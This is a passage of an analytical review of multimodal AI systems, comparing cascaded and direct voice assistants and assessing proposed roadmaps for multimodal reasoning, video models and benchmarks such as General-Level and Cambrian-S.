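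Billa also paired Whisper with the same language model that each open direct model contained, so that differences in reasoning would not distort the comparison. When the direct model Ultravox and its matching chain both misclassified a news story's topic, they gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Billa found words of the transcript emerging in the layers of two direct models. When he removed the text information from these layers, the models could no longer do the task. A network without a separate recogniser may therefore still learn to produce something like a transcript.

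In Billa's tests, noise hurt the direct models more than the chains, the reverse of the EVA-Bench result. Billa tested older models, and Whisper is unusually robust to noise. Billa's tasks were also less sensitive to small errors, since a system can identify the topic of a news story with several words missing but cannot look up a booking if one letter of the code is wrong. Neither study shows that one design always handles noise better.

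### What companies deploy

The latest assistants divide the work between models. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-Live 1* describes a voice model that passes reasoning and tool use to a separate system. The voice model accepts sound and text, but not images or video. According to *One model talks another one thinks*, it decides many times a second whether to talk, listen, wait or interrupt. OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live* explains that a larger model can work on a difficult question while the conversation continues.

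OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API* reports large gains from this design. GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than the company's previous voice model on a test of simultaneous listening and speaking. It also ranked first on a test of customer-service tasks, but only when paired with the much larger GPT-6 Astra.

Other developers also divide the work between systems. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a voice system in front of a separate reasoning system as a common design for assistants that carry out tasks. Ordinary chains remain in use because a company can choose, test and replace each part.

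Voice assistants went from a chain of components to one model, and then to two models that work in parallel. The single model handled both hearing and speaking, which avoided the lost information and delay caused by passing text between components. Engineers then moved reasoning back to a separate model because the best language models are too slow to manage the timing of a conversation. Speech recognition reached a similar design when engineers joined speech encoders to pre-trained language models.

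### Did the old order recur?

One can find the three stages by looking only at how systems joined their inputs. In 1980, Bolt wrote a rule for joining them. Audio-visual recognisers used a weighted probability model in the 1990s and 2000s. From 2015, networks learned from data how to join inputs, first in a small layer between trained parts and later throughout a whole model. This is good evidence for the weak claim that, over time, systems learn more of what people used to specify.

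This history is poor evidence for the strong claim, because the examples come from different tasks and no single task went through all three stages. Captioning went from a mixture of templates and statistics to a neural network in four years. Audio-visual speech recognition had a long statistical stage but no clear rule-based one. Voice assistants based on language models had neural components from the start.

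What multimodal systems inherited from earlier systems explains the dates better. Audio-visual recognition took hidden Markov models, and then attention, from speech recognition. Vinyals's captioning network combined an image classifier with a translation design that had appeared only about a year earlier. Connected models inherited trained networks as well as methods. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) found that, across 34 language models, a language model's abilities with text predicted how well a connected model built from it would do on visual tasks.

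Native models don't start from trained language networks, but they still benefit from training on text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the amount of visual data fixed and added up to 200 billion tokens of text. Each addition made the models better at understanding images, and more text also improved the images they generated.

The history of multimodal systems therefore adds little independent support to the argument, since these fields may have changed together because researchers copied methods and reused models. Multimodal systems also do not have to repeat the early stages, because researchers can add a new kind of input by starting with a pre-trained encoder and a transformer. They may still repeat one part of the old pattern, the replacement of separately trained parts with a single network. So far, the evidence for that is converging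 error curves for images and a partial change in voice assistants, where companies have already begun to combine single networks with separate models again.

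## Proposed next stages for multimodal systems

Multimodal systems could pass through predictable stages of their own, even though they may not repeat those of speech recognition. Since 2023, researchers have published several lists of the steps they expect. If the next stages can be named in advance, at least one of these lists should correctly predict the steps and their order.

Some lists of stages rank ways of building a system, while others rank what a system can do. *SEED-Bench* (2024), an example of the second kind, ranks models by what they accept and produce. At the lowest level, L0, a model takes in text and produces text. At the highest, L4, it can take in and produce any mixture of text and images.

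A system can rank high on one kind of ladder and low on the other. A chain of separate programs could reach L4, although it would be at the bottom of most ladders of method. The reverse also happens. *UEval* (2026) tested open models such as Janus-Pro and BAGEL, which both interpret and generate images. They are designed to produce either text or an image in one run, so the testers had to give them every question twice. GPT-5 and Gemini produced both in a single reply. The testers used GPT-5 through its ordinary chat interface, which doesn't show whether one network or several produced the answer.

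### From separate modules to native reasoning

One 2025 roadmap for multimodal reasoning has four steps, ordered by method. Checking whether the total is right in a photograph of a restaurant bill can illustrate them.

1. One program reads the figures and another adds them up.
2. A language model with an image encoder writes a sentence or two of reasoning before it answers.
3. Engineers train the same kind of model by trial and error to reason at length, still in text.
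4. A native model learns to reason from text, images, sound and interaction together, so that reasoning no longer starts as a skill with text.

The first three steps happened in roughly this order between the mid-2010s and 2025. But they had already happened when the roadmap appeared, so only the fourth is a forecast. That forecast would be wrong if the best systems were still language models with encoders attached, or if engineers divided them into more parts.

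The fourth step had not clearly arrived by late 2026. *ThinkWise* (2026), a November paper on multimodal reasoning, still describes multimodal models as language models extended to other kinds of data. It also says that a dominant training approach is to reward correct final answers, which belongs to the third step. This is only one paper, and the largest companies publish little about their designs. In voice assistants, though, OpenAI has moved away from the fourth step by handing difficult reasoning to a separate model.

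### Tools, programs and generated images

Su, Xia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thinking with Images for Multimodal Reasoning* that models usually encode an image once and then reason only in text, so they cannot return to the image for a detail that the encoding lost. They expect models to use images during reasoning, in three stages. Their example is a person who wants to fit a larger sofa into a cluttered room.

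1. The model calls ready-made tools. One finds the furniture and another measures the free space, which is 1.5 metres. The sofa needs 2 metres, so it won't fit there.
2. The model writes its own program, which draws a floor plan and tries out different arrangements.
3. The model generates a picture of the rearranged room, examines it and notices that the sofa now blocks a path.

Su and colleagues add that the stages are not strictly linear. Even a model that could generate a video of the whole move should just measure the door to check whether the sofa will go through. This is sensible, but it makes the roadmap hard to refute, because any mixture of the three methods is compatible with it. A firmer version would predict that models will come to do most visual reasoning with generated images. That prediction would be wrong if the best systems kept using tools and programs wherever exact measurements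 matter.

The first two stages arrived almost together. In late 2022 Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi published VisProg, in which a language model writes short programs that call vision tools. Visual ChatGPT, in which a language model picks tools during a conversation, followed a few months later.

The third stage depends on whether generated pictures are reliable. Su and colleagues argue that an impossible plan will produce a visibly nonsensical picture, which would let the model detect its mistake. For example, a model planning how a robot arm should pick up an apple might generate a frame in which the gripper hits a glass. But an image generator could also make errors that don't look wrong, such as drawing a sofa slightly too small for a room plan.

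### Ranking models by synergy

*On Path to Multimodal Generalist* (Fei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes General-Level, a five-level scale of ability based on "synergy". Synergy means that what a model learns from one task or kind of data improves its performance on another. Level 1 systems are specialists, and Level 2 systems handle many tasks but show no synergy. Level 3 requires synergy between tasks, Level 4 between understanding and generation, and Level 5 across all kinds of data, including text.

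The direct way to measure synergy would be to train one model on task A, another on task B and a third on both. The project's web page, *Does higher performance across tasks indicate a stronger capability of MLLM*, explains that this is impractical because existing multimodal large language models (MLLMs) have usually learned both tasks already. General-Level therefore assumes that a general model that beats the best specialist at a task does so through synergy.

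Here is how the scoring works for a model with invented scores on four tasks:

| Task | General model | Best specialist | Score counted from Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, task 1 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Understanding, task 2 | 60 | 70 | 0 |
| Generation, task 1 | 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Generation, task 2 | 40 | 60 | 0 |

The Level 2 score is the average of 70 for understanding and 45 for generation, or 57.5. At Level 3 only the wins count, so the averages fall to 40 and 25 and the score to 32.5. Level 4 uses the harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance:

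2 × 40 × 25 / (40 + 25) = 30.8

If the model had won neither generation task, its Level 3 score would be 20 and its Level 4 score zero. To score at Level 5, a model must also beat specialist language systems on text tasks.

Fei and colleagues tested over 100 models on more than 700 tasks and found none at Level 5. In a talk with the same title, Fei (2025) reported that few models beat the specialists on any task, and that most handled only one kind of data besides text. Synergy was strongest between images and video. Language helped with other kinds of data, but none of them significantly helped with language.

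These results cannot test whether the levels come in the predicted order, because the scoring guarantees that order. Level 3 counts only some of the points that Level 2 counts, and a harmonic mean is never larger than an ordinary average. A model therefore cannot score at Level 4 without scoring at Level 3.

The assumption about specialists is also weak. A general model may beat a specialist without any help from other tasks, because it is larger or was trained on more examples of the same task. It may also lose despite synergy, because specialists are trained on data made for the test. Fei concedes that the comparison is unfair but considers it necessary.

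Experiments that change one kind of training data at a time are better evidence. The 2026 pretraining experiments found transfer in both directions between text and images. Native training improved spatial reasoning, though it did not broadly improve language performance. This gain is the kind of help for language that Level 5 requires and that Fei did not find.

### From naming objects to predicting events

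Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cambrian-S*, propose a ladder of ability for video. It starts from a model that understands only text and adds four stages:

1. The model names objects and describes their properties and relations.
2. It follows a continuous stream, remembers earlier events and responds as things happen.
3. It works out the three-dimensional layout behind the picture and how that changes.
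4. It predicts what will come next, and uses surprise to decide what deserves attention and memory.

They judged that models of late 2025 were strong at the first stage, were limited at the third, and lacked the fourth. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that GPT-5 struggled with questions about three-dimensional space, which supports their judgement about the third stage. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so neither the judgement nor the finding shows what the best models of December 2026 can do.

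Yang and colleagues also checked what existing video tests measure. They gave an image model 32 frames from each video, a single frame, written captions of the frames, or no visual input. On several popular tests, the model scored more than 20 percentage points above chance with captions alone. A model can therefore do fairly well on a video test using abilities from the lowest stages.

The paper's own test has two parts. In the first, a model watches a video tour of indoor rooms that lasts up to four hours. Editors have inserted an odd object, such as a teddy bear, in four places, and the model must list those places in order. In the second, the model must count all the objects of one type, such as chairs, across many rooms without counting any twice.

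More training data did not solve these tasks. Yang and colleagues trained a model, also called Cambrian-S, on a new collection of spatial questions. Its score on an older spatial test rose by more than 30 points, but it still did poorly on the new one. They then added a part that predicts an internal description of the next frame. A large error counts as surprise, and the program then keeps the frame in memory or starts a new segment of the video. With this addition, the program clearly beat Google's Gemini 2.5 on both tasks, and Yang and colleagues presented it as a first step towards a new paradigm.

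*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) soon disputed this reading. Its researchers built a program that solved the teddy-bear task almost perfectly by examining each frame separately with an image encoder, with no video model, language model or long-term memory. The counting task also had a shortcut. Its videos never returned to the same room, so a program could treat every new segment as a new room and add up the counts. Such a program would report eight chairs if a room with four appeared twice. The researchers tested Cambrian-S by repeating whole videos, which leaves the right answer unchanged, and concluded that it relied largely on the shortcut.

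The high scores were therefore weak evidence that the program had reached the fourth stage. They don't count against the stage itself, but testing whether a program has reached it would require revisited rooms and moving objects.

Other tests raise doubts about whether abilities form a single sequence. *BloomVQA* (2023) sorted questions about pictures into six levels of comprehension and predicted that models that passed a higher level would do better on the lower ones. This held for some levels and models but not others. *MIBench* (2026) found that models did worse on its second level, which combines text and images from everyday situations, than on its third, which covers science. One likely reason is that people define levels by what they find hard, while models are trained on a lot of scientific text.

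MIBench also found that enlarging the open model Qwen2.5-VL from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters left its accuracy on the harder combined tasks below 50%. That model dates from early 2025, so this result too may be out of date.

### LeCun's case against generating every detail

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote Cambrian-S, has argued since 2022 that models should not learn about the world by generating pictures or video. In a video of a ball rolling past a tree on a windy day, the ball's path is predictable but the movement of each leaf is not. If the leaves fill 10,000 pixels and the ball 100, most of a video generator's error comes from the leaves, so most of the training goes toward details that nobody could predict.

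LeCun's alternative is to predict an internal representation of the next frames:

error = ‖P(E(current frames)) − E(next frames)‖²

E is an encoder that turns video into a list of numbers, P is a network that predicts the next list, and the double bars denote the distance between the predicted and actual lists. The encoder can omit the leaves because the model doesn't have to redraw them. But if E gave the same list for every video, the error would be zero and the model would have learned nothing. Engineers guard against this, for example by calculating the actual list with a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

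Some direct evidence supports LeCun's view. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, LeCun and colleagues showed models pairs of videos, one of them physically impossible, as when an object vanishes behind a screen. A model that predicted representations usually had a higher prediction error on the impossible video. A model that predicted pixels did little better than chance at telling the videos apart. Later that year Meta trained a larger model of LeCun's type, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for robot arms in laboratories it had no data from.

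Planning a grasp, however, is much narrower than general visual intelligence. LeCun's models also differ less from video generators than it may seem, since most leading generators work on compressed representations too, although these must keep enough detail to rebuild the picture. His forecast would be wrong if such generators learned to predict physical events and guide robots as well as his models do with a similar amount of computation.

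### Video models and the analogy with language models

Researchers at Google DeepMind expect progress to come from generation. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, argue by analogy:

1. Language processing once used a separate model for each task, such as translation or summarising.
2. Large models trained to continue text from the internet replaced most of them, because users could simply describe a new task.
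3. Video generators also learn to continue their data, on a similar scale.
4. They can already do many visual tasks that nobody trained them for.
5. They will therefore become general-purpose models for vision.

To support the fourth step, Wiedemer and colleagues tested Veo 3, a Google model that makes eight-second videos from a starting image and a written instruction. They tried 62 tasks, generated 12 videos for each and judged the results themselves. The tasks progress from perceiving a scene to modelling it, changing it and reasoning about it. The averages below are calculated from their success rates and exclude an inkblot test, which has no right answer.

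| Level | Examples | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Removing blur 100%, finding edges 92%, colouring each object separately 33% | 83% |
| Modelling | Reflections in a metal ball 100%, a floating bottle cap 58%, the effect of a burner's flame 25% | 64% |
| Manipulation | Opening a jar with robot hands 100%, turning a selfie into a formal portrait 42%, adding colour to a photograph 8% | 62% |
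| Reasoning | A small Sudoku 67%, a mouse in a maze 17%, sorting numbers 8% | 44% |

The averages fall from level to level, as the ladder predicts, but the levels overlap widely. For example, Veo 3 succeeded in every attempt at a reasoning task, continuing a sequence of arrows, but almost always failed to add colour to a photograph.

A result from Veo 3 bears on Su and colleagues' hope that impossible plans will look wrong. When the instruction was to retrieve a walnut from an aquarium, 92% of the model's videos showed someone getting it out with a tool. The tool avoided passing through the glass in only 8% of videos, so most showed an impossible plan succeeding.

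A language model also rewrites the user's instruction before the video model receives it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve several other key tasks, including the mazes.

### Reliability and cost

Wiedemer and colleagues measured seven tasks more carefully, usually counting the best of ten attempts. On mazes of five by five squares, Veo 3 succeeded at least once in 78% of cases, compared with 14% for Veo 2, a model about half a year older. A model that solved each maze in only 14% of single attempts would reach the same 78%:

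1 − (1 − 0.14)¹⁰ = 0.78

In another task, Veo 3 had to line up between one and nine animals so that a program could count them. It got the number right within ten attempts in up to 93% of cases, but ten random guesses would include the right number in 69%. Allowing ten attempts is useful for a maze, because a program can check each path, but less useful for a task such as marking the edges in a photograph, where choosing the best attempt requires already having the correct answer.

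At detecting edges, Veo 3's best of ten attempts scored 0.77, compared with 0.90 for a specialised program. Some of the edges counted as errors were real, but the people who labelled the photographs had left them out. On visual analogies, Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size but did worse than chance on reflections and rotations. In a test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best-worded instruction beat the worst by 40 to 64 percentage points.

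In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Veo 3 was good at keeping short scenes consistent but weak at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. They concluded that the model was "not yet reliable" as a reasoner by itself but might work well alongside a dedicated reasoning model.

Wiedemer and colleagues reply that early language models such as GPT-3 also did worse than specialised models on many tasks and were expensive to run. They cite an estimate that the cost of running language models at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, and they expect the cost of running video models to fall too.

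Cost may matter more in vision, though. Veo 3 generates 192 frames of video to mark the edges in one photograph. A car's camera system has to process many images a second, which favours small specialised networks even if large ones become much cheaper. Language processing has also not shifted to general models as uniformly as the analogy suggests. General models now lead in translation, but companies still use small dedicated speech recognisers because they are fast.

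The analogy also doesn't establish that video generators will become the general vision models. Google's image editor, Nano Banana, did about as well as Veo 3 at separating objects and as well or better on rectangular mazes, though it failed on irregular ones. Language models with image encoders already answer questions about pictures without generating any. One model could replace most specialised vision programs, as Wiedemer and colleagues suggest, without being a video generator.

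### Does generating images improve understanding?

Su, Wiedemer and their colleagues expect generation to help models understand, while LeCun expects it to be a distraction. The evidence so far falls between these views. In the MetaMorph experiments of 2024, Shengbang Tong and colleagues found that learning to understand images and learning to generate them helped each other, but that training data for understanding improved both skills more than training data for generation.

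*Unison* (2026) tested models that can both understand and generate, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. The models were usually better at understanding. Combining the two skills helped overall, but a model that was strong in one did not necessarily do well when it had to alternate between them for several rounds.

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that models with a smaller gap between understanding and generation score higher on a test that requires both. It treats closing the gap as a precondition for synergy between the two skills. A correlation can't establish that, since better training could narrow the gap and raise the score without one causing the other.

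### Which steps have come

| Proposal | Came in the expected order | Came together or out of order | Not established by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules to native reasoning | Modules, short reasoning, long reasoning | None | Reasoning learned from all kinds of data together |
| Thinking with images | Generated images after tools and programs | Tools and programs | Generated images as the main way to reason about pictures |
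| General-Level | Not testable, because the scoring fixes the order | Not testable | Broad improvement in language from other kinds of data |
| Cambrian-S | Naming objects before understanding space | Continuous streams, in sound before video | Using prediction to organise memory, without a shortcut |
| Video models as general vision models | Perception before reasoning, on average | Some success at all four levels in one model | Replacement of most specialised vision programs |

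The entry on continuous streams refers to GPT-Live, which handles continuous sound but not video. A single sequence of stages for all kinds of data does not show such differences.

Even after models reach a stage, users may see little difference. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) gave five models requests that called for particular kinds of output, such as images or sound. GPT-5.4 produced about 34% of the expected kinds, Gemini 3.1 Pro 24% and Claude Opus 4.6 15%. All three fell far short of SEED-Bench's top level, where a model freely mixes text and images, though newer models have since replaced them.

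Researchers wrote down most of the steps that came in order after they had already happened, so those steps are little evidence of foresight. None of the proposals gives a date for the remaining steps. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) lists predicting when skills will transfer from one kind of data to another as an open question. The forecasts also conflict, since LeCun expects models to stop generating details while Su, Wiedemer and their colleagues expect generation to become central. With so many competing roadmaps, one will probably look right in hindsight, but that would be weak evidence that anyone could have identified it beforehand.
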